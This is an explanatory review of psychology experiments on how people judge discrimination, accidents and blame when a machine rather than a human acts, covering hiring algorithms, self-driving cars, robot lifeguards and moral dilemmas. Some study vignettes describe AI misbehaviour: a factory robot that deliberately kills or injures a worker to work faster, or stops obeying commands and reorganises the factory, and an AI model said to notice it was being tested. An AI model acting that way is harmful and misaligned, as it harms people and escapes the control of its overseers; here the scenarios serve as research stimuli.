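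Bigman and colleagues think outrage didn't change because two effects canceled out. In their statistical model, the humanlike description added about 9 points of outrage by making the algorithm seem prejudiced, and some other influence removed almost exactly as many. They suggest that people trust and forgive humanlike machines more, but they didn't measure trust or forgiveness in this experiment. A simpler possible explanation is that outrage raises ratings of prejudice and not the reverse. Changing how prejudiced the algorithm seems should then leave outrage unchanged. The model would still show two canceling effects, because prejudice and outrage are correlated for other reasons.

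### Anger at the company

People can be calm about an algorithm and still be angry at the company that uses it. Bigman and colleagues twice asked 458 Americans how outraged they were at the company AeonTech, first after participants learned who screened its applications and again after they learned about the discrimination.

Before the news of discrimination, outrage averaged 24 out of 100 when the company used an algorithm and 11 when it used a person. Afterwards the averages were 64.5 and 60.2, which were not reliably different. Outrage rose less for the algorithm (41 points against 49), and Bigman and colleagues regard this as evidence that discrimination by an algorithm provokes less outrage. But the company that used the algorithm did not face less outrage in the end, because people had disliked its methods from the start.

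In a study with a clearer result, 211 participants each read about one company that used an algorithm to hire and one that used an HR specialist. When both companies discriminated against women, participants judged the one with the algorithm less negatively (54 against 60). When both hired unusually many women, they judged the one with the algorithm less positively (42 against 51). This fits the explanation based on motive, since an algorithm doesn't seem to intend either to help women or to harm them.

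In the legal experiment, 225 men judged whether AeonTech was liable for intentional discrimination under US civil rights law. Support for liability averaged 67 out of 100 when the specialist had discriminated and 49 when the algorithm had. But the researchers had told them that this kind of lawsuit requires proof of intentional prejudice, so participants who saw less prejudice in the algorithm may have applied the rule correctly. They might answer differently about a claim that doesn't depend on intent.

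Bigman and colleagues recruited only men because they wanted reactions from people the discrimination didn't target. Women may react differently. In the UK sample, men were clearly less outraged by the algorithm than by the human, but the difference among women was marginal. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

### Agency, feeling and a possible remedy

The deficit also appears outside Europe and North America. In *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 176 people in China three stories about discrimination by either an AI system or a human manager. In one, a technology company rejects experienced applicants because they didn't attend prestigious universities. In another, more than 80% of the people chosen for layoffs at a company are over 35. In the third, an advertising agency fills new management posts almost entirely with men, although more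 women applied.

| Type of discrimination | Response to AI (1–7) | Response to human (1–7) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Education | 4.14 | 5.05 |
| Age | 4.39 | 5.30 |
| Gender | 4.49 | 5.28 |

These averages combine 15 questions about moral judgments, emotions and the desire to act, for example by punishing the decision-maker. When Hu and colleagues separated the three, people rated the AI's decisions half a point less immoral than the humans' (4.68 against 5.18), but the gap was more than twice as large for emotions such as anger (4.24 against 5.32) and for the desire to act (4.00 against 5.15).

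Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker response to people thinking that machines lack agency and experience. The theory of dyadic morality already treats agency as necessary for holding someone to account, but it associates experience mainly with victims. Hu and colleagues argue that a wrongdoer needs experience too, because someone who can't feel pain or joy can't really understand what a decision does to others. On this account, people would see a machine as an incomplete moral agent even if it could plan well.

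To test the role of agency, researchers had some participants read about Claude 3, an AI model that had seemed to notice it was being tested, while others read a neutral history of machines. All of them then read a version of the AeonTech story. When the story involved an AI, the passage about Claude raised the moral response from 4.79 to 5.30. A passage about unusually self-aware people made no reliable difference to responses to a human manager (5.60 without it and 5.51 with it). In a similar experiment with 200 people, a passage about AI that can recognize and respond to emotions also strengthened condemnation of the AI but not of the human.

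These experiments show that people react more strongly to discrimination by a machine after reading that machines have richer minds. But the experiments don't separate agency from experience very well. The passage on agency said that the AI longed for freedom and that many users thought it was conscious, which suggests feelings as much as planning. In a follow-up survey, ratings of agency and experience correlated at 0.83, so it is hard to tell which one matters.

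The claim about experience also conflicts with moral typecasting, which implies that people should have some sympathy for an algorithm with feelings. Bigman and colleagues similarly suggest that people forgive humanlike machines.

Hu and colleagues tested two ways to strengthen people's reactions to wrongdoing by AI. They gave the AI a more humanlike design, and they raised people's expectations of it so that its bad behavior would be more disappointing. According to the summary of their study, each method worked in a randomized experiment, and the two together worked better than either alone.

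This is hard to reconcile with the American experiment, in which a humanlike description left outrage unchanged. Differences in measurement may explain the conflict, since Hu and colleagues included moral judgments and the desire to punish, while Bigman and colleagues asked only about anger, outrage and disgust. The descriptions and countries also differed. A humanlike design is still an odd remedy for discrimination, because it makes people angrier by changing their beliefs about the software rather than by telling them anything new about what happened to the applicants. Information about sexist programmers also restored the missing anger, without requiring anyone to think that a hiring program has feelings.

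### Does it depend on the kind of wrong?

Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, looked beyond discrimination and compared how people perceive harm, unfairness, betrayal, disrespect for authority, impurity and oppression by humans and machines. These violate the five foundations of Moral Foundations Theory and a sixth, liberty, that some versions include.

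For two studies, researchers rewrote short scenes about people to fit machines. In one of the scenes about harm, a weight-loss kiosk tells a woman that she looks fat in her jeans. In other scenes, a robot referee makes bad calls to help its favorite team, a robotic mascot boos its own school, and a robot in a morgue charges its spare battery on top of a corpse. In the better-controlled study, 281 people each read six scenes, either all about machines or all about humans in closely matched situations.

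Participants judged the machines' acts only slightly less wrong than the humans' on average (3.41 against 3.56 on a five-point scale), but blamed the machines much less (2.34 against 3.88). They thought 82% of the humans' acts were intentional and 44% of the machines'. The average strength of their emotional response ranged from 2.60 to 3.93 across the machine scenes and from 2.67 to 3.94 across the human ones. These nearly identical ranges hint that the outrage deficit may not extend to every kind of wrong, although participants weren't asked specifically about anger.

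In both studies, people thought harm and disrespect for authority were less wrong when a machine was responsible. Many didn't think a machine could wrong an authority at all. When a smart home system turned up the television while its owner was talking about his military service, or a robot turned its back on its user, 39% of the answers were that nothing immoral had happened, compared with 18% when the scenario involved a human instead. But people judged unfairness to be just as wrong from a machine as from a human.

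This is a mixed result for dyadic morality. The theory predicts that harm by a weak agent will seem less wrong, and it did. But if unfairness is only another form of harm, it should have seemed less wrong too. Instead, harm was the worst type of violation when humans did it (4.12), and unfairness was the worst when machines did it (3.94). This pattern fits better with the view that people respond to injustice as well as to harm. Each type had only two to four scenes, though, and the harm scenes were mostly insults.

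Maninger and Shank see more support for the theory in the blame ratings. The more wrong an act seemed, the more blame people assigned, but this connection was weaker for machines than for humans. Harm was the only type of violation without a reliable difference, and they take this as support for the idea that harm is the most fundamental wrong. However, the estimated connection for harm was also weaker for machines, and with only 279 ratings the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Machines also received less blame than humans overall, so people did not treat a harmful machine just like a person.

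Their unfairness scenes involved bribery, a judge with a conflict of interest, a biased referee and a polling place that favored one party, but none involved discrimination against women. The finding that people judged unfairness equally wrong is therefore compatible with less anger at a sexist hiring algorithm, especially as Hu and colleagues found a smaller difference in moral judgments than in emotions.

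### When the algorithm seems more sexist

The evidence about prejudice is mixed. In May 2022, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson presented a poster at a psychology conference titled *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman also led the work on the outrage deficit, so the conflicting findings come partly from the same researcher.

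If people always saw more sexism in algorithms than in people, the main explanation for the weaker anger at algorithms would fail. But the published abstract has only two sentences of substance. It gives no stories, average ratings or effect sizes, and doesn't mention outrage. The finding doesn't appear to have led to a journal article or an explanation of why it contradicts the earlier results.

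The poster should therefore count for less than the eight detailed experiments, but it can't be dismissed. Some participants may have thought of the algorithm's makers, or of the years of biased decisions it had learned from. When Bigman and colleagues asked 183 people where an algorithm's bias comes from, they found similar support for three explanations: that the algorithm copied earlier decisions, that it followed its programmers' beliefs, and that it decided independently. A story that suggests the programmers were sexist can make an algorithm seem more prejudiced, but nobody has shown that this explains the poster's findings.

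Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) report in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* that putting a hiring algorithm in the context of existing inequality can have unintended consequences, and that how researchers describe the inequality affects how unjust the algorithm seems.

The people most affected may also see an algorithm differently from the bystanders in most of these experiments. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026) say that how groups protected by discrimination law react is still a major unanswered question.

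### What could follow from muted anger

Bigman and colleagues don't consider weaker anger at algorithms irrational, because a biased algorithm may have no ill will and can be easier to correct than a biased person. But anger moves people to punish unfairness and organize against it, so they worry that discrimination that causes less anger may go unnoticed and unopposed. They also warn that a company that blames its algorithm may protect its reputation while making discrimination seem more acceptable.

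Hu and colleagues similarly fear that organizations may use AI to avoid responsibility, that victims may find it harder to get redress, and that society's moral standards may gradually decline.

Researchers have tested parts of this prediction. The Chinese participants had less desire to act against an AI, and Hu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were less willing to sign a petition against a discriminatory system if an AI had designed it. Signing a petition is the closest of these measures to collective action. But the Norwegian technology workers, though less outraged by the program than by Mr. Davie, showed no reliable difference in how much they wanted their company to apologize, investigate and try to hire more women. With 155 people, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but it shows that people can be less outraged without an equally clear drop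 in their demands for change.

There is better evidence that moral emotions can affect how people treat a company. *Is It Fair to be Accurate?* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues, 2026) compared reactions to companies that chose either an accurate but gender-biased algorithm or a fairer but less accurate one. Condemning emotions such as anger helped explain why people would speak badly of the company with the biased algorithm. But the experiments had no human decision-maker for comparison, so they can't show whether people would have criticized a biased manager more.

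All these studies measured what people said they felt or would do after reading a story. None tracked real complaints, boycotts or lawsuits to see whether fewer people act when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. People also have to know about discrimination before they can be angry about it. The public heard about Amazon's program from the news, but a rejected applicant usually can't compare her rating with anyone else's, so she may never learn that an algorithm discriminated against her.

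## Why are machines judged more harshly in some cases and more mildly in others?

After an unlucky accident, people tend to judge a driverless car more harshly than a human driver. But they are usually less angry when a hiring algorithm marks down women than when a manager does. César Hidalgo, who led the team behind *How Humans Judge Machines*, thinks one principle explains both results, which he states in Scientific American as "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes."

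On this view, people mostly excuse a driver who injures a pedestrian by accident, because the driver meant no harm, but they judge a self-driving car by the injury. When a manager deliberately rejects women, people hold the bad intention heavily against the manager, but intention matters much less when they judge an algorithm that rejects women.

### The moral function

Hidalgo's team turned the principle into an equation, called a moral function, that predicts how wrong people will think an act is from how harmful and how intentional they think it is:

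wrongness = *a* × harm + *b* × intention + *c* × harm × intention

Harm and intention are participants' ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The weight *a* is how much harm matters by itself, *b* is how much intention matters by itself, and *c* is the extra wrongness when an act is both harmful and intentional. The researchers estimate the weights separately for judgments of humans and judgments of machines.

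The weights and ratings in this table are invented, to show how the equation works. The weights for humans are *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.5, and those for machines are *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.1.

| Invented example | Wrongness, human | Wrongness, machine |
|---|---|---|
| Accident (harm 0.8, intention 0.1) | 0.08 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.15 | 0.40 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42 |
| Deliberate discrimination (harm 0.6, intention 0.9) | 0.06 + 0.27 + 0.27 = 0.60 | 0.30 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.44 |

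People judge the machine more harshly than the human in the accident scenario but less harshly in the discrimination scenario, even though the weights are the same in both. A general preference for humans couldn't produce this reversal, because it would make the machine look worse by the same amount in every scenario.

People usually see less intention in an algorithm than in a manager, although the example assumes they see the same amount. If they rated the algorithm's intention at 0.5 instead of 0.9, its wrongness would fall further, to 0.38. People may therefore judge a machine differently because they perceive its act differently, for example as less intentional, or because they perceive the act in the same way but give harm and intention different weights. Dyadic morality attributes the difference mainly to perception, and Hidalgo attributes it mainly to the weights.

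*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) estimated the weights from the answers of 625 people in the UK. Each participant read nine short stories about Alice, who was a human for 118 participants and a machine for the rest. Eight of the stories came from *How Humans Judge Machines*, including the ones about the grave, the falling tree and biased university admissions. In the other, Alice causes a head-on collision by making a mistake while directing traffic. Participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each action was.

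| Estimated weight | Alice is human | Alice is a machine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harm (*a*) | 0.204 | 0.334 |
| Intention (*b*) | 0.372 | 0.216 |
| Harm × intention (*c*) | 0.226 | 0.158 |
| Starting value | 0.161 | 0.199 |

The starting value is the predicted wrongness of an act in which people see no harm and no intention. With these estimates, the invented accident above would score 0.38 for a human and 0.50 for a machine, and the invented discrimination would score 0.74 for a human and 0.68 for a machine. The machine is still judged more harshly for the accident and more mildly for the discrimination, but the differences are much smaller than with the invented weights.

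The estimates also suggest that people care about a machine's intentions, though less than about a human's. For an act of medium harm (0.5), going from no intention to full intention raises the predicted wrongness by 0.30 for a machine and 0.49 for a human. Hidalgo's claim in Scientific American that intent is "irrelevant" to how people judge machines is therefore too strong.

Harm and intention also predict judgments of machines less well than judgments of humans. Together they accounted for 51% of the variation in wrongness ratings when the agent was human but only 27% when it was a machine, so people must also have been responding to something else. The equation leaves out injustice, for example, which predicted wrongness better than harm did in several of the studies that compared the two.

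Since the same people gave all three ratings, the equation also can't show what caused what.

### Machines with more agency

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people apply a different rule to machines because they see a different kind of mind in them. They wrote four descriptions of the machine Alice, changing a few words to make it seem high or low in agency (the capacity to plan and act) and high or low in experience (the capacity to feel). Each participant read one description, rated Alice's mental abilities, and then judged the nine stories.

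People judged the machine more like a human when it seemed to have more agency, but seeming to have more experience made no consistent difference. Across all combinations of harm and intention, the predicted wrongness for a machine differed from that for a human by an average of about 0.07 when the machine had low perceived agency and 0.03 when it had high perceived agency.

The table applies their simplified equations to the same two invented cases.

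| Who acts | Accident | Deliberate discrimination |
|---|---:|---:|
| Machine with low agency | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Machine with high agency | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Human | 0.38 | 0.74 |

According to these equations, describing a machine as able to plan should make people more forgiving of its accidents and less forgiving of its deliberate wrongs. This prediction is useful because, under most explanations, agency would shift judgments in only one direction.

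The evidence is better for accidents than for deliberate wrongs. In both versions of the analysis, harm had less weight for most acts when the machine had more agency. Whether intention had more weight depends on how Zhang and colleagues simplified their equations. They dropped every term that was not statistically reliable in both versions. One of these terms lowered the weight of intention for machines with high agency, and it was reliable in the version that controlled for differences between participants. With that term included, more agency increased the weight of intention only for very harmful acts, those rated above about 0.79.

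The result for experience also conflicts with the Chinese study of discrimination by AI, in which reading about AI that can recognize and respond to emotions made people condemn the AI more strongly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that particular feelings, such as guilt or remorse, may matter even if experience in general does not.

### Less blame for a robot after a worse outcome

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found that people blamed a machine less when the outcome was worse, the opposite of what we would expect if they judged machines by outcomes.

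In one study, 513 Americans each read one of twelve versions of a story in which Jarvis manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence", and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. In a dry season, the fertilizer severely pollutes the water and many people become ill, while in a rainy season, the rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody becomes ill. The participants rated how wrong Jarvis's action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

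Jarvis's knowledge had by far the largest effect. Participants thought the action was wrong only if Jarvis knew about the pollution, whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. They blamed the company about as much as the employee. But when people became ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also blamed the robot less in this case than when the rain prevented any harm, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect.

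Stuart and Kneer offer three possible explanations. When someone has been hurt, people may look for a human who is really responsible, and so hold back from blaming the robot. They may see blame as a way to teach, and think it more useful to teach the human behind a serious harm than the robot. Or they may want to make an example of someone, and unplugging a robot wouldn't deter other robots. Stuart and Kneer favor the first explanation, but didn't ask participants how much they blamed the robot's owner or maker.

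The evidence for this effect is not very strong. The drop in blame between the rainy and the dry season was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer hadn't predicted the drop, and they tested it with only one story. The evidence that people blamed the robot less than the employee after a harmful outcome is stronger.

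Even without the inverse effect, the experiment is a problem for Hidalgo's principle, because the outcome had little effect on how wrong people thought the action was, for both the robot and the humans. Stuart and Kneer also tested outcomes more directly than Zhang and colleagues did, by randomly varying what happened in a single story. Zhang and colleagues compared ratings across nine stories, in which the more harmful acts may also have been more careless or unfair. However, a participant could think that spreading a dangerous fertilizer is harmful whatever the weather, so the rain may have changed the actual damage more than the perceived harm.

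The claim about intentions has better support. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) told 2,647 people about a collision at a busy intersection between another car and either a human-driven taxi or a self-driving car. In some versions, assigned at random, the taxi driver or self-driving car hit the other car intentionally. This raised blame by 11.9 points out of 100 for the human and 5.8 for the self-driving car. The effect was about twice as large for the human, as Hidalgo would expect, although the researchers describe the difference as negligible.

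### Negative feelings and high expectations

Chu and colleagues found that people blamed machines more harshly without having stronger negative feelings. Some researchers think people judge machines more harshly because a machine's mistakes upset them more, but this finding shows that can't be the whole explanation.

People may also sympathize more with the human. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* found that participants generally judged human drivers' actions in accident dilemmas more morally permissible than those of autonomous vehicles. The researchers suggest that people may dislike the idea of machines making life-and-death decisions, or may find it easier to imagine themselves as a driver torn between two terrible options. People might also make allowances for a driver who has only a split second to react. Sympathy would explain why people forgive an unlucky driver but not a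 prejudiced manager, since few would want to imagine themselves in the manager's place. But the researchers say more work is needed to identify the reason.

Others think people expect more of machines. Hidalgo writes that we tend to compare AI with perfection instead of with a human doing the same thing. "Expect" can mean that people predict a car will drive better than a person, or that they demand it does, even if they doubt it can.

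*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) gives some reason to doubt the first version. People took the difficulty of the situation into account when judging mistakes by both automated vehicles and human drivers, but they blamed the vehicles more regardless. Some situations may be harder for a machine and others for a person. If people blamed machines more only because they predicted better driving, the difference should disappear in situations where they expect machines to struggle. Someone who demands better driving, rather than predicts it, could still say that a car that can't handle a situation shouldn't be on the road.

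The intersection experiment suggests that people may also be guessing at details they haven't been told. Stojilović and colleagues first told participants very little about how the collision happened. Participants blamed the self-driving car slightly more than the taxi driver (64.0 against 59.8 out of 100, a *d* of 0.16). They then learned five facts, one at a time: whether the driver or car had wanted the crash, had caused it intentionally, could have foreseen it, was good at driving, and had tried to prevent it. By the end, blame had risen to about 73 on average, with no reliable difference between the car and the driver.

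Perhaps people assume worse things about a self-driving car when they don't know what happened, and correct themselves once they do. Alternatively, five strong pieces of evidence may have outweighed a small initial difference. Either way, short scenarios that leave out what the driver or car knew and tried to do may exaggerate how differently people judge the two.

### Different norms for robots

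People may also think that a robot and a person should do different things in the same situation. They would then judge each more harshly for breaking the rule that applies to it, so they could judge a machine more harshly or more mildly than a person for the same action, depending on what the action was.

The main evidence comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues. In their coal mine dilemma, which Hidalgo's team later borrowed, a repairman or repair robot can divert a train so that it kills one miner instead of four. In the original work, people blamed the human more for diverting the train and the robot more for doing nothing.

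*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) reports three further experiments that also varied the robot's appearance. Most participants saw drawings of a human, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary AI system. In the third experiment, the agent could save the four miners by dropping a heavy cart on the tracks instead of diverting the train. The table gives the average blame, from 0 to 100, in the two experiments where the pattern appeared. The figures for the first are from the version with neutral wording, which didn't emphasize the single miner.

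| Experiment and agent | Acts to save the four miners | Does nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| First, human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| First, mechanical-looking robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Third, mechanical-looking robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

People blamed the robot slightly more than the human for letting four miners die, but much less for sacrificing one person to save them. Most of the difference therefore comes from people judging the human harshly for sacrificing someone, not from judging the robot harshly for standing by.

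The robot's appearance also seemed to matter. People blamed the humanoid robot and the AI system much as they blamed the human, more for acting than for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a mechanical-looking robot makes people think of a rational decision-maker less affected by guilt. They also suggest that most people have no clear picture of an "AI" and may fall back on what they would consider right for anyone.

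These results need some caution. The second and largest experiment, with 941 people, didn't reproduce the pattern, as people blamed the mechanical-looking robot more for acting, too. In the third, the difference between human and robot in the conditions with drawings fell just short of the usual standard for statistical reliability. In each experiment, roughly a quarter to a third of the participants also said that a machine wasn't a proper target of blame, and many of them set its blame to zero. Judgments of wrongness, unlike blame, showed no reliable difference between human and robot in any of the three experiments.

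People may also accept different excuses from humans and machines. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about a missile strike that would stop a terrorist attack but risk a child's life. People blamed a human pilot far more for canceling the strike than for launching it, but they blamed an autonomous drone or an AI about the same amount for either decision. Malle and colleagues suggest that people may not grant machines the same moral justifications they grant humans. For example, a pilot who launches the strike can say he was following orders, but people may not accept that excuse for a drone.

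The mine dilemma can't show whether people apply different norms to robots, such as a special duty to act, or judge robots by results, as Hidalgo's principle holds. Saving four people is the better outcome, so people would blame the robot for doing nothing in either case. The dilemma also compares acting with doing nothing, and a robot that does nothing may seem broken.

Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, avoided both problems in eight experiments with 3,752 participants. Two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and everyone falls into the sea. A human or robot lifeguard has time to rescue either the two motorboaters or the fisherman. The lifeguard cannot choose to do nothing, and saving more lives means saving the people who caused the accident.

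People judged the robot lifeguard more negatively when it saved the two motorboaters than when it saved the one innocent fisherman, so they were not judging it only by outcomes. In a later experiment, the people in the two boats were equally at fault or equally innocent. Participants then preferred the lifeguard to save two people, and they judged a robot that saved only one more harshly than a human who did the same (*d* = 0.26).

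Across the experiments, people judged the robot slightly more negatively than the human, by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference was 0.29 when the lifeguard rescued people who were to blame for the accident, and 0.06, which was not statistically reliable, when it rescued someone innocent. Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots more strictly to whichever moral standard is most obvious in the situation. People seem to judge a robot's bad decision more harshly than a human's, but rate its good decision about the same.

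Earlier research on nurses showed a similar pattern. People judged a robot nurse more negatively than a human nurse for forcibly medicating a patient. When the nurse refused to do so, people judged the robot at least as favorably as the human.

This explanation works well for rescues and forced medication, and for the driverless cars that received more blame than human drivers for breaking traffic laws. It works badly for hiring, because rejecting women for being women clearly violates a moral standard, so people should be especially hard on the algorithm, yet in most of the experiments they were less outraged by it than by a human. Sundvall and colleagues mostly asked how acceptable or wrong a decision was, rather than how angry it made people. Perhaps people judge a machine more strictly for breaking a rule but need to see a motive before they get angry.

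*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no double standard in three studies with 628 participants. Participants read about a human and a machine that acted independently but both contributed to a harmful outcome in driving, medicine or the military. Either could follow or violate a norm. Violating the norm drew more blame, and this effect was about the same for humans and machines. In the third study, when blame for either the human or the machine rose, blame for the other fell.

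The findings of Meier and colleagues don't contradict the idea that people have different norms for robots. Malle and colleagues used dilemmas in which people disagree about the right thing to do, so people could apply one rule to repairmen and another to robots. Meier and colleagues specified who had violated a norm, and once people know that, they may not need to consider whether the violator is a machine. Having a human and a machine in the same story may also encourage people to treat them alike, because unequal treatment is easier to notice.

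The result conflicts with the stricter standards that Sundvall and colleagues found, but the difference they found was small. Three studies with 628 people in total could easily have missed it.

### What the average hides

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 162 studies that compared how people respond to a human and to a machine in the same role. On average, people attributed less responsibility to machines, by about half a standard deviation (−0.51 on a scale similar to Cohen's *d*).

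That average comes from only 12 of the 162 studies, because most of the others measured other things, such as trust, enjoyment or task performance. About 82% of the variation in the 12 studies' results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average of half a standard deviation isn't a good guess for any particular situation.

The difference was −0.63 in the nine studies that asked people to imagine an interaction, but only −0.19, and not statistically significant, in the three studies where people interacted with the machine or person in real time. The first group of studies took place online and the second in a laboratory, so it is impossible to tell whether the type of interaction or the setting explains the smaller difference. Three studies are also too few to show that the difference disappears in real life.

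Zhou and colleagues combined studies of responsibility for good outcomes with studies of responsibility for bad ones. Suppose people blame a machine exactly as much as a human for a failure but give it much less credit for a success, a difference of −1.0. An equal mix of the two kinds of study would then average −0.5, even though people blamed the machine as much as the human.

They also included only studies in which participants interacted, or imagined interacting, with a single human or machine partner. Most research on crashes and hiring instead asks people to judge events that happen to strangers. A customer who shares a task with a chatbot may divide responsibility very differently from someone reading about a dead pedestrian. The average is therefore compatible with people blaming a driverless car more than a human driver.

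None of the studies involved generative AI, the technology behind current chatbots. Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024, and most of the machines they found ran on older machine learning or fixed rules, or had a human secretly controlling them. If perceived agency affects judgments, as Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo think, people may judge machines that can plan and carry out a day's work more as they judge humans.

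### When is the difference a mistake?

Judging a machine differently from a person is a mistake if nothing relevant differs between them. Someone who thinks worse of an act just because a machine did it is prejudiced. But people could also have good reasons for judging machines more harshly, and the experiments rarely distinguish these from prejudice.

One good reason to judge machines more harshly is that many of them can share a fault. If a car misjudges a lane change because of its software, every car with the same software may do the same, whereas one driver's mistake is little evidence of how other people drive. It makes sense to be more alarmed by the car's mistake and to want the other cars with that software off the road. But a shared fault doesn't make a pedestrian's injury any worse, so it can't justify a higher rating of the harm she suffered.

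People may also generalize too far. According to *The AI Double Standard* (2024), humans judge all AIs for the actions of one. This is sensible if the AIs run the same software, but not if they are a self-driving taxi from one company and a medical chatbot from another, which may have nothing in common except being called AI.

Whether people can repair the fault also matters, but it could make judgments either harsher or milder. An engineer can correct a program and send the correction to every car overnight, while a careless driver may stay careless for decades, so people have less reason to fear the car in the future. But they have more reason to complain loudly about the first crash, because the complaint may lead to a repair, and to condemn a company that knew about the fault and left it alone. This reason for harsher judgment applies mainly to the people who maintain the machine, because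 they are the ones who can neglect to update it.

It can also be fair to demand more from a machine. A driverless car doesn't get drunk or tired, and it may be able to look in every direction at once. We excuse a driver who panics with half a second to react, but a driverless car's makers can spend years deciding what it should do in an emergency. The designers of a robot lifeguard could likewise have considered beforehand whom it should save. But a higher standard is fair only if a machine could meet it. When a tree falls and no maneuver could have saved the pedestrian, the car shouldn't be judged more harshly because it has better sensors than a human driver.

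Milder judgments can also be mistaken. Even if it is reasonable to be less angry at a hiring algorithm because it has no ill will, that doesn't mean the women it rejected have less to complain about. The inverse outcome effect is even harder to defend. The robot on the potato farm did the same thing with the same information in the dry and rainy seasons. People may well have wanted to blame someone else when the neighbors became ill, but this doesn't make the robot's decision any better.

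To separate prejudice from these reasons, researchers could give the human the features usually found only in machines. Suppose a car turns into the path of a cyclist. In the machine version, the fault is either unique to that car or present in 50,000 others. In the human version, the driver either made a personal mistake or learned the maneuver at a driving school that has taught it to 50,000 people. The researchers could also vary whether an update or a day of retraining would correct the mistake, and whether the driver and the car had the same view of the road and the same time to react. Participants would separately rate the harm to the cyclist, the wrongness of the turn, the blame the driver or car deserves, and the danger of further accidents.

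If people judge machines more harshly because the same fault can affect many machines, they should judge the car and the driver alike when both faults are unique or both are widespread. If people do so because machines are easier to correct, the difference in judgment should disappear when updating the car and retraining the driver would work equally well. If people hold the car to a higher standard because they think it can see more and react faster, the difference should disappear when the car and the driver have the same abilities. A difference that remained when all of these were equal would be good evidence of prejudice, especially if it appeared in the ratings of harm to the cyclist, which none of these reasons should affect.

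Such an experiment would have to be large. In the intersection study, the initial difference in blame was only 0.16 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, researchers need about 600 people in each of two groups. For the same chance of showing that the difference disappears when, for example, both faults are widespread, they need about 4,900 people across four groups, nearly twice as many as Stojilović and colleagues recruited.

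## Does more perceived harm bring more blame on an AI system and its developers?

Most of the experiments so far compared a person and a machine that caused the same harm. Researchers can also vary what the machine does to test whether people blame it and its developers more when the harm is worse.

Dyadic morality suggests that people who see a machine hurt someone will attribute more of a mind to it, because they expect a wrong to have a culprit, and will then blame it more. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022), in *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested a version of this explanation in three experiments about a factory robot.

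### A robot that hurts someone on purpose

Lucy maintains the machines at a car-parts factory in Michigan, where a robot named George welds plates onto truck bumpers. George takes commands from people, learns from its surroundings, and recognizes faces and voices. One day it crushes Lucy's head and kills her.

In the first experiment, 276 Americans each read one of three versions of this story. In one, George has learned that it works faster without Lucy's interference and kills her intentionally. In another, it malfunctions, fails to recognize her and kills her by accident. In the third, George isn't supposed to be in the area that day, and readers don't learn why it hit her.

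Participants rated how much the robot George, the company and the developers deserved blame, condemnation and punishment, and the researchers combined these ratings into a blame score from 1 to 7. George's average score was 4.35 when it killed Lucy on purpose, 3.49 when the story gave no motive, and 2.93 when it killed her by accident. The scores for the company and the developers barely changed.

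The other two experiments used less serious outcomes and compared only intentional and accidental versions. In one, with 186 participants, George cut Lucy's finger. In the other, with 151 participants, George stopped taking Lucy's commands and changed how the factory worked, which cost the company several big orders and about 20% of its quarterly profit.

| Outcome and who receives the blame | Accident | On purpose | Cohen's *d* |
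|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Lucy dies** | | | |
| Robot | 2.93 | 4.35 | 0.65 |
| Company | 5.52 | 5.33 | not reliable |
| Developers | 5.94 | 6.13 | not reliable |
| **Lucy's finger is cut** | | | |
| Robot | 2.00 | 4.30 | 1.06 |
| Company | 4.32 | 4.80 | 0.28 |
| Developers | 4.86 | 5.39 | 0.35 |
| **The company loses money** | | | |
| Robot | 2.37 | 3.57 | 0.57 |
| Company | 3.98 | 4.57 | 0.35 |
| Developers | 4.56 | 5.46 | 0.60 |

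When nobody died, people also blamed the company and the developers more if the robot had acted on purpose. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba suggest that a death is serious enough for people to blame the company and the developers heavily whether or not the robot acted on purpose.

Developers received the most blame in every version. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba think this may be because developers are closer to the product than the company that uses it, and so seem better able to prevent the harm. In one of the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, the developer also received more blame than the AI system. Average blame for the developer was 78 in one condition and 82 in another, compared with 49 and 68 for the AI system. The difference between conditions was reliable only for the AI system.

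Participants also blamed the company when the company itself lost money. This fits poorly with moral typecasting, the idea that people struggle to see a victim as a culprit. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba had relied on that idea when they left Lucy off the list of possible culprits. A company may be an exception because people don't think it can suffer.

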